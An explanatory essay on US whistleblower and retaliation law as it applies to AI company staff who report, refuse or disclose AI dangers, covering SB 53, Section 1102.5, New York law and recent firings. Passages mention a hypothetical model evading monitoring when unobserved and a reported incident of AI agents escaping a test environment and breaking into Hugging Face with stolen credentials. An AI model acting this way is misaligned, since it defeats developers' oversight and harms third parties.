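# Legal protection for employees who refuse, disobey or disclose because they fear an AI system

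## What does a worker risk by defying instructions, and how does the law test belief?

Whistleblower law determines when workers may report their employer's conduct without losing their jobs, and related rules determine when they may refuse an order. Legislators wrote most of these laws to address fraud and unsafe workplaces, so they apply awkwardly to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Staff at these companies may believe a system is dangerous long before anyone outside has seen it, and sometimes while no law forbids building it. California partly addressed this problem in September 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers developers of the most powerful models. Where the act doesn't apply, staff there depend on older, more general law.

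That older law starts from at-will employment, the US default rule that an employer may fire a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. Under Section 2922 of the California Labor Code (2024), either party may end a job that has no fixed term by giving notice. The law forbids enough reasons for firing that employers' own advisers urge caution. CalChamber, in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, warns businesses that at-will status alone will not defend them against most wrongful-termination suits or charges of retaliation. Retaliation means firing, demoting or otherwise punishing a worker for an act the law protects. In Britain and Germany, by contrast, most employers need a justification to dismiss a worker who has served a qualifying period.

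Section 2856 of the California Labor Code (2025) requires employees to "substantially comply with all the directions" of their employer about their work, except where obedience is impossible or unlawful, or would impose new and unreasonable burdens. The section lists no exception for danger, so on its face it requires workers to follow an instruction that is alarming but legal.

### Four ways to defy an instruction

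Suppose an engineer works for a Californian AI developer that is training a new model. An internal test suggests that the model evades monitoring by behaving differently when the company's oversight software is not recording. The engineer thinks the result is real, but an equally qualified colleague thinks the test is faulty. Their manager has read the result and tells the engineer to proceed.

The engineer could report the result, for instance to a more senior manager or a government agency. The engineer could also refuse to do any more work on the model, without obstructing colleagues who continue, or interfere by halting the training run without authority. Finally, the engineer could disclose the result to a journalist or an independent researcher.

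The same document can be a report or an outside disclosure, depending on who receives it. The general whistleblower provision in the California Code (2024), Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers information that an employee gives to a public agency or the police, to a boss, or to a colleague whose job includes investigating or correcting the problem. It also covers testimony to a public body holding an inquiry, but it does not include newspapers among the recipients.

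All four acts can lead to dismissal, which at an AI company usually means losing stock as well as a salary. These companies pay much of their compensation in stock that vests (becomes the worker's own) over several years, and vesting normally stops on the day employment ends.

A company could also sue an engineer who halted a run for the value of the wasted computing time. It could sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement or for taking trade secrets if an engineer gave results to an outsider. Confidentiality agreements sometimes restrict more than the law allows. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes a letter in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, required staff to get approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI has said it has since corrected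 the agreements.

Workers realistically risk criminal charges mainly for interference and outside disclosure. California's Penal Code makes it a crime to disrupt computer services knowingly and without permission, and federal law punishes the theft of trade secrets. A civilian in a private company who merely refuses a task has ordinarily committed no crime, although a soldier's disobedience can itself be an offense.

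### Three kinds of shield

The law offers three different kinds of protection against these exposures, and each works against a different opponent.

A ban on retaliation forbids an employer to fire a worker for a particular reason and gives the worker a claim for damages if the employer does so anyway. Section 1102.5 and the whistleblower provisions of SB 53 are bans of this kind.

An excuse from criminal liability limits what a prosecutor can do. The main example is the necessity defense, in which the accused admits breaking the law but argues that doing so prevented a greater and imminent harm and that no lawful alternative remained.

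The last kind is a rule that the order was not binding, so a worker who disobeyed it breached no duty. Section 2856 contains such a rule in its exception for unlawful directions, and military law has one for illegal orders.

An acquittal does not necessarily protect an employee from being fired or sued, though people who reason about these cases morally tend to assume that someone who was right to act must be safe. Suppose the engineer halts the run, prosecutors bring a charge, and a jury accepts the necessity defense. The state can't punish the engineer, but the employer was not a party to the trial and can still dismiss the engineer for shutting down equipment without permission. At-will employment makes that lawful unless another rule forbids it, and neither Section 1102.5 nor SB 53 lists unauthorized shutdowns among the acts it protects. The company could probably also sue for its losses,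 because a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

An engineer with a strong retaliation claim over a report to the state Attorney General also cannot use that claim as a defense to a charge of stealing unrelated files when leaving the company. Proving that an order was not binding answers an accusation of disobedience, but an at-will employer can fire the worker without making that accusation. The worker still needs a rule that prohibits the firing.

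### Four tests of belief

Most of these protections depend partly on what the worker believed and how good the grounds for that belief were. Courts and legislatures use four tests, listed here from least demanding to strictest.

- Honest belief, which statutes often call good faith: the worker really held the belief, whether or not it was well founded. SB 53, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for certain safety staff who believe "in good faith" that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger, so a sincere hunch is enough to use it.
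- Reasonable belief: the worker held the belief, and someone with the same facts, training and experience could have held it too. An accountant who tells a state agency that the company is underpaying its taxes keeps the protection of Section 1102.5 even if auditors later find the returns correct, provided the figures gave "reasonable cause to believe" otherwise.
- Actual violation: the law protects the worker only if the conduct really was, or would have been, unlawful. Section 1102.5 protects refusal to take part in an activity "that would result" in a violation, so on a literal reading a driver who turns down a load as overweight loses protection if the scales prove it legal.
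- Manifest illegality: a person of ordinary sense and understanding would know the order to be illegal. An order to shoot prisoners who have surrendered meets this test, which military courts use chiefly to decide when a soldier who obeyed has no excuse.

In practice, these tests differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake. Under a test of reasonable belief, an employer has to tolerate a worker who was sensible but wrong. If the test is actual violation, the worker bears the consequences, however careful the reasoning was, and may learn the answer only years later, when a court rules. The second test gives little guidance to an engineer who has a disputed test result and a manager who wants an answer today.

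The law also tests what the belief is about. Section 1102.5 covers a belief that the company is breaking the law, but not a belief only that a model is dangerous. Advocate Magazine's *Protecting whistleblowers*, written for trial lawyers, interprets the statute's "reasonable cause" as an actual belief with some legal foundation. The engineer may therefore have excellent technical evidence and still fail because the training run would break no rule. The Institute for Law & AI says that new AI risks often involve no clear legal violation. SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting some staff who report a catastrophic risk even where nobody has broken a law.

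### How a worker proves retaliation

Employers seldom say they are firing someone for making a report. They cite performance or a reorganization, and sometimes that is the real reason. Retaliation cases are therefore mostly disputes about why the employer acted, and the outcome often depends on who has to prove what.

Under the American statutes that matter most here, the worker must first show an act that the statute protects, that the employer knew of it, and that it was a contributing factor in the firing or other punishment. The worker must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. If the worker does so, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

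The leading case on what a worker must prove is that of Trevor Murray, who researched mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. Federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and again in January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor, who had recently given him a strong performance review, told him not to alienate the desk and later recommended his removal. UBS fired him about a month after the second complaint. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud or breaches of securities law, and won $903,300 at trial. A federal appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent".

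The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). It took "retaliatory intent" to mean something like animus, or ill will, and found no such requirement in the text. An employer discriminates against a whistleblower by treating that person worse because of the report, with or without hostility. The justices also reasoned that Congress had shifted the burden of proof because intent is hard to prove directly, and that requiring separate proof of animus would defeat that purpose. An engineer suing under a statute of this type therefore does not need evidence of hostility, such as an angry email. A manager who likes the engineer still retaliates by treating them worse, even with regret, because he has concluded that someone who files safety reports is not a team player.

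When the case went back, the Second Circuit vacated Murray's verdict again, on a different ground, in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. Two of the three appeals judges thought this too loose, since a factor must actually help to cause the firing. Their example was a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before it dismisses a whistleblower for an unrelated reason. The whistleblower's report affects how the dismissal happens but does not help to cause it. Murray told the Supreme Court in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that eight other federal circuits had adopted the looser definition. The justices declined to take the case on November 24, 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025), so the disagreement remains.

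California has a similar rule to the federal one in a separate statute, Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, which Justice Kruger (2022) explained for the state's Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* Wallen Lawson sold PPG's paint in Lowe's stores. According to Lawson, his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong color so that Lowe's would have to discount it and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained twice to an ethics hotline and told the supervisor that he would not take part. He was also missing his sales targets, and PPG fired him. A federal trial court rejected his claim because he could not show that poor performance was a pretext, a false reason covering the real one. Kruger held that the court had used the wrong test. Under Section 1102.6, a worker can meet the initial burden even when legitimate reasons also played a part, and the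 employer must then prove that those reasons would have been enough by themselves.

On intent, Kruger's opinion and the later federal ruling probably differ more in wording than in substance. Kruger wrote that liability under Section 1102.6 requires proof of retaliatory intent, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a requirement of ill will. But Justice Samuel Alito's concurrence stressed that a worker must still show intent to discriminate, meaning that the report was among the reasons for the firing, and Kruger's opinion can be read the same way. It also quotes the looser "tends to affect in any way" definition with apparent approval, which should help an engineer in California more than the Second Circuit's version would.

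Timing can also help a worker prove retaliation. A California law in force since January 2024 presumes retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected act, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. The California Public Agency Labor & Employment Blog's *New Year, New Rebuttable Presumption!* (2024) lists Section 1102.5 among the provisions the law amended. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), which describes the bill as introduced, instead ties the presumption to Section 98.6 of the Labor Code and to the Equal Pay Act. A whistleblower may therefore have to bring the claim under Section 98.6 to benefit from the presumption.

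Two of these rules have awkward consequences for the engineer. Because a claim requires that the employer knew of the protected act, reporting anonymously makes retaliation less likely but also harder to prove. Lawson's hotline complaints were anonymous, but he had also objected to his supervisor in person. The employer's defense matters even more to anyone tempted to combine the four acts. If the engineer reports the test result on Monday and halts the training run on Tuesday, the report may well be protected and may well have contributed to the firing. The company will answer that it would have fired anyone who shut down a run without permission, and on those facts it should have little trouble proving this, even by clear and convincing evidence.

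## What has happened to AI staff who objected or disclosed?

Since 2024, at least seven people have lost their jobs at AI companies after raising concerns about safety or security. Five worked at OpenAI, one at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and one at Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots. OpenAI and Figure deny that the concerns were the reason. Only two of the seven appear to have sued, so most of the evidence is public statements not made under oath.

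### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

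OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni around October 1, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they deny wrongdoing and describe what each of them had been doing.

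Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. His defense is that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it, and he followed those policies as they stood at the time.

Balesni had been working on commitments between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. Developers monitor advanced models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out before they answer, and some new designs could make that reasoning harder to follow. Negotiating these commitments required talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed this outreach with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted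 him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), quotes that remark.

Wang says the charge against her concerns an executive's email and does not involve anyone outside OpenAI. The company had given her access to the email for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove the access once she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so, and her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

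All three also deny giving the news site The Information the material for a September article on less monitorable designs at OpenAI. They say the article undermined their own work on limiting such designs. They also mention a staff rumor about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

The three researchers write that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor and that nobody yet knows how to deploy a model safely without monitoring it, so companies should not make the problem worse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarizes reporting by CNBC and TechCrunch, notes that all three had posted on X in September, calling for slower development or highlighting safety concerns. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

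OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, and that the firings were not about raising safety concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). An internal memo praised the researchers' work. A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken. Forlini notes that the company has not linked the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation, although Korbak says it did so directly to him.

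Outsiders can't check either account. OpenAI's most important claim is of misconduct it has not described, so no public evidence supports it. Its silence does not show that its case is weak, since employers often say little about dismissals and an at-will employer owes the public no reason. The researchers have naturally described only conduct they can defend.

Koch and his co-authors, who advocate for whistleblowers, accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing people for doing so. They say that two days before the firings, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Their argument assumes that the sharing was the real reason for the firings. OpenAI says it is finalizing contracts with outside assessors, and a company can want auditors while objecting to how one employee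 dealt with them. The letter's complaint about unclear rules is harder to answer, because if OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, Korbak may have had no way to know the limits.

If the three sued, their cases would differ. Korbak and Balesni report that OpenAI objects to the outside contact itself, so a court would have to decide whether the law protects that contact. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code does not obviously cover what an employee tells METR, which is neither a public agency nor anyone's manager at OpenAI. Wang would first have to identify a protected report, and her posts on X probably were not one. OpenAI would then argue that it would have fired her anyway for opening an executive's email, which is separate from any warning about AI. Her prompt confession, if it happened as she describes, would make that argument harder to prove.

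None of the three appears to have sued or complained to an agency by December 2026. This is weak evidence of whether they intend to, because California generally allows three years to sue under Section 1102.5.

### Devin Kim and xAI

Kim joined xAI in 2024, on the team that refines Grok after its initial training, and later led work on research tools. He alleges that he repeatedly warned the company's leaders that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and requests for help with weapons. According to his complaint, xAI fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his safety findings to those leaders.

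He sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, on June 9, 2026, in the Superior Court of California for Santa Clara County. He wants compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the companies acted unlawfully. He also says the firing cost him stock. That loss could be large, because SpaceX was then preparing a public offering expected to raise about $75 billion, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026).

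The California employment firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, in *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, says the main issue is whether the firing broke the state's whistleblower protections, and points to Section 1102.5. That section covers reports to a boss, so whom Kim told should not be much of a problem. What he reported is more of a problem, because the section's wording covers only suspected violations of law, though the firm reads it as protecting reports of a threat to public health or safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says most state whistleblower laws have the same limit, with New York's an exception.

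Kim's warning about weapons of mass destruction may therefore be his weakest in court, although it concerns the gravest potential harm. Many laws forbid discrimination, but it is less clear which law a developer breaks by releasing a model with poor safeguards against requests for help building such weapons. Misinformation is mostly legal. The discrimination warnings probably give him his strongest claim, provided he can name a law that he reasonably thought xAI was breaking. He cannot rely on SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, months after he lost his job.

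He alleges that he was fired days before a scheduled safety presentation, and that timing would help him show that he was fired because of his warnings. California's 90-day presumption of retaliation could also apply if the warnings were protected and recent enough. The accounts published when he sued give only his side, and the court does not appear to have ruled on his claims.

### Robert Gruendel and Figure AI

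Gruendel's dispute concerns physical injury, where danger is easier to measure. He was responsible for product safety at Figure and sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him that September, days after he made his most direct and best-documented safety complaints. He says he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had already cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door.

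He also alleges that Figure gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors, and that he warned this could look like fraud. That allegation may matter more in court than the refrigerator door, because misleading investors is illegal. Building a very strong robot is legal, although workplace-safety law could apply if the robots endangered Figure's own staff. Gruendel can therefore connect his fear to a recognized legal violation more easily than Kim can.

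When he sued, Figure said that it had fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were false. The poor-performance defense could succeed without Figure showing that its robots were safe.

### Two other dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. After a major security incident, he had sent the board a memo about weaknesses in the company's security. According to his account, relayed by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo and called worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. He says that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was getting "a firing and not a warning".

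The Information's headline, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, gives a different reason for Aschenbrenner's firing. He has said that the alleged leak was a safety planning document, which he sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material. OpenAI has denied that his warnings to the board led to his departure.

thezvi concludes that, if Aschenbrenner's statements are true, this sounds like retaliation against a whistleblower. In the ordinary sense of the word, that seems right. The legal answer is less certain, even if OpenAI said exactly what he reports. An employer's admission that it fired someone over a memo settles why it acted, but not whether the law protected the memo, and having weak defenses against foreign spies is not in itself illegal.

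OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team, in January 2026. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues, who describe the case without naming her, report that the firing came within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating.

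Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for a federal whistleblower law, write that almost no one could prove this firing was retaliation. They are probably right, but the main obstacle may be that she would first have to show her objections were legally protected. An executive's objection to a lawful product is usually just a business disagreement. Her child-safety concerns might be protected if she reasonably believed the launch would break a law protecting minors.

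### Why employers seldom argue about the danger

The five disputes involving these seven people all concern reporting or the handling of information. Kim, Gruendel and Beiermeister objected inside their companies, as did Aschenbrenner, who also sent a document to outsiders. The dispute over the three safety researchers concerns outside contacts and an email account. No worker in the five disputes refused an assigned task or interfered with a system. The closest case to a refusal is Daniel Kokotajlo's. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in stock by declining to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, though this was a contract rather than an instruction about his work.

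The five disputes are a small, non-random sample. Three involve OpenAI, which attracts more press attention than its competitors. Refusals are also easy to miss, because a manager can quietly give the task to someone else and a researcher with other job offers can resign. Many employers require staff to settle disputes in private arbitration, which, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, keeps the disputes out of public view. The absence of interference is probably more informative, because a company that lost an expensive training run to sabotage would have reason to sue or call the police, and either would tend to leave a public record.

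Where employers have publicly answered these disputes, they have said little about whether the worker's fear was reasonable. OpenAI agrees with much of what its three former researchers believe. Bot Mutiny reports that the company endorsed their recommendations in its memo. OpenAI also accepted the need to keep models monitorable in its public statement.

Employers have good legal reasons to avoid that argument. Under a test of reasonable belief, a company gains little by showing that its model was safe. It would have to show that no one with the same training and evidence could have shared the worker's fear, which is difficult when other experts do share it. Arguing the point in court could also force the company to hand over its internal safety tests. An employer that cites poor performance or a broken rule avoids both problems and may still win.

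Information rules are especially useful to an employer because safety researchers work almost entirely with confidential material. A researcher can hardly warn anyone about a model without describing test results, and confidentiality policies usually cover those results whether or not they are alarming, so the same email can be both a safety warning and a breach of policy. What happens to the engineer with the disputed test result may therefore depend less on how convincing the result is than on whom they send it to, what they remove first, and whether they have written permission. Korbak's experience suggests that permission matters most when the rules are still changing, since he and OpenAI now disagree about what his job allowed.

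## How sure must staff be before reporting an AI danger?

Staff who report a danger to a manager or an authority rarely have to be right to be protected. American, European and British law mostly requires a reasonable belief. The laws differ much more over what the worker must believe. Some protect only workers who believe the company is breaking the law, while others also protect those who believe it is endangering people.

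### The federal model of reasonable belief

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which Trevor Murray sued UBS, contains the usual American test. It protects an employee who "reasonably believes" that conduct violates the federal statutes on mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, any rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission, or any federal law on fraud against shareholders.

The leading interpretation comes from *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011), a decision by the U.S. Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board. Kathy Sylvester and Theresa Neuschafer worked for Parexel, which tests drugs for their manufacturers. According to their complaints, Neuschafer noticed in March 2006 that four patients' charts were missing the times of cognitive tests, and a colleague filled the gaps with the current time. Both women reported this as false clinical data, and a manager told Neuschafer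 it was "no big deal". Parexel fired both of them that summer, telling Sylvester that she was not a team player and Neuschafer that her personality did not fit in.

An administrative law judge dismissed the employees' claims, partly because they had not described an actual fraud on shareholders. The board reversed the decision. Its test had a subjective part, whether the employee really held the belief, and an objective part, whether a reasonable person with the same training and experience would have held it. Training can raise the standard. The board cited a ruling that excused a worker with limited education but suggested that a legal expert might be held to a higher standard. By the same logic, a court may be less willing to excuse an AI researcher than a recruiter for misreading a test result.

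Under *Sylvester*, employees are protected even if their belief is mistaken, as long as it is reasonable. They are also protected when they warn of a violation that has not happened yet, if facts they know make it likely. They don't have to explain to their manager why the belief is reasonable. The board rejected an older requirement that reports relate "definitively and specifically" to a listed law, a phrase from nuclear safety cases. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted much of this reasoning in *Wiest v. Lynch* (2013).

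The test is generous, but the act covers only public companies and their contractors, and it protects reports of fraud rather than danger. Sylvester and Neuschafer could connect the charts to fraud because Parexel told shareholders that it strictly followed clinical standards. An engineer at a listed AI company who sees colleagues falsify safety results for a customer could make a similar argument. If the results are alarming but honestly reported, the act probably doesn't protect an engineer who discloses them.

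### California's general rule

Section 1102.5(b) of the California Labor Code uses almost the same test, "reasonable cause to believe", but covers far more laws. An employee in any industry may report a suspected violation of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The protection applies even when reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for most safety researchers. It also applies when an employer punishes someone because it thinks they have made a report or are about to.

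The manager in the running example has already read the test result, but that does not matter under Section 1102.5(b). California's Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023) that telling an employer about a violation counts as disclosing it even if the employer already knew. In that case, a nightclub worker had complained to the owner that he had not paid her.

The rule excludes contractors as well as reports that allege only danger. The Institute for Law & AI points out that AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models and to attack them in search of weaknesses.

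SB 53 indirectly extended the rule to more safety concerns by creating new duties for companies. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false statements about such risks. They and smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken one of these duties can report it under Section 1102.5(b). The Institute for Law & AI observes that employees can for the first time correct a company's public claims about its safety framework, although only by telling the authorities.

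### SB 53 and dangers that break no law

SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk is in Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Stricter duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 the Institute counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as large. The numbers have probably grown since, because developers use more computing power with each generation of models.

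Only a "covered employee" may use the new protection. The act defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and this causes injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
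- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior.

It is unclear how many people this definition covers. On a broad reading, it includes anyone who works on information security, since theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk. The Institute thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered but expects that a court may have to decide. An engineer who trains models and happens to see an alarming result can't be sure of being covered.

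Section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires an employee to have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". That danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.

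The Institute notes that under these conditions, an employee who foresees 49 deaths, or hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, can't make a protected report. A cyberattack that a human directs doesn't count either, however large it is. The wording may also exclude some of the financial harm that the definition of catastrophic risk seems to include, because a disaster could cause over $1 billion in damage without endangering anyone's health or safety.

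Despite these thresholds, an employee does not have to be certain of a disaster, or even think it probable. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the act sets no minimum probability. The employee needs good grounds to believe that a serious risk exists. The difficulty is showing how a particular test result could lead to harm on that scale.

A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, to a "federal authority", to a superior, or to another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The act does not define "federal authority", and the term may leave out members of Congress. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee can still report a violation of law to that office under Section 1102.5(b), but not a danger that breaks no law.

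### When good faith is enough to report but not for protection

A covered employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must run. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

The ban on retaliation still requires reasonable cause. If a safety researcher submits an honest hunch through the channel, and the company works out who sent it and fires the researcher, the researcher has no claim under Section 1107.1(a), despite having used the channel as the act intends. The Institute expects companies will often be able to identify the sender, especially if only a small group can use the channel, and the act doesn't expressly forbid them to try.

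A low threshold for internal tips makes sense because a company can check a weak suspicion with little effort, and weak suspicions are sometimes right. But an employee who reads only the rules for the internal reporting channel could easily assume that good faith is also enough to protect their job. The safest course is to write down the evidence before using the channel.

An employee who has reasonable cause gets substantial help from the courts. The burdens of proof are the same as under Section 1102.6. Before trial, a judge can order the company to stop retaliating if there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the law. The judge must consider whether the firing would scare other staff out of speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. For someone whose stock is still vesting, returning to work during the lawsuit could be worth more than damages years later. The company can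 still fire the employee for unrelated conduct.

Retaliation can bring a state fine of up to $10,000, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. For a developer that only just qualifies as large, $10,000 is 0.002 percent of annual revenue, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

### How SB 53 changed, and whether Congress could override it

Lawmakers originally planned to protect more people. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a March 2025 draft that would have let any employee of a covered developer report a "critical risk", without requiring a "specific and substantial danger". Later amendments added that phrase and restricted reports of danger to covered employees. They also widened the bill in one respect, by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

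Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" fairly describes what the law offers staff outside safety roles who fear a danger that breaks no rule, but it is too strong for the law as a whole, because every employee can still report a breach of the company's safety duties.

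Congress could still override SB 53, and several proposals would do so. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would override state AI rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the wording could reach all three state laws on frontier developers. The draft has its own section on retaliation, so staff might exchange one set of protections for another. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws.

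Congress could weaken even Section 1102.5(b), which the proposals do not primarily target, by suspending the duty to follow a published safety framework. Ignoring the framework would then no longer be a violation that an employee could report.

None of these proposals appears to have become law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in August, shows only one enacted AI statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images. The executive branch has tried litigation instead. In January, the Attorney General announced a litigation unit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department joined a challenge to Colorado's AI law, the only one that President Trump's executive order had named. No similar suit against SB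 53 appears to have followed, and the act remains in force.

### New York protects reports of danger by any employee

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law gives staff outside safety roles more protection than SB 53 does. It protects an employee who reports something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't list the ways the harm must come about. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors.

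New York's law used to be among the harshest. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), the state's highest court held that a worker needed an actual violation, not just a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Amendments that took effect in January 2022 made reasonable belief sufficient and removed a requirement that the violation also endanger the public. The law also protects refusals.

Before reporting to a public body, an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. "Good faith" describes this effort and does not lower the standard of belief the employee must meet. The employee can skip this step when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the employee reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. Employees can seek reinstatement, lost pay and, if the employer acted willfully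 or maliciously, punitive damages.

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, adds no whistleblower protection. Lawmakers dropped such provisions from an early draft, and Section 740 already provided most of the same protection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will then have to publish safety frameworks and disclose serious incidents, which will help whistleblowers by giving them more violations to report.

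### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), which would set a national rule, has been before Congress since May 15, 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in the U.S. Senate. The House version is H.R.3460.

The bill would protect reports of two kinds of problem. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal the most advanced AI technology. The memo about weak security that Leopold Aschenbrenner says he sent to OpenAI's board would fit this definition well, although no existing law clearly protected it. The second is an "AI violation", which can be a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

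Under the U.S. Senate bill, a worker would need only a reasonable belief that the conduct is an AI violation or vulnerability, a test that follows Sarbanes-Oxley. Current and former employees and independent contractors would qualify, and they could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. The bill applies to anyone in commerce who pays such workers, so it would cover a hospital that uses AI as well as the company that built the model.

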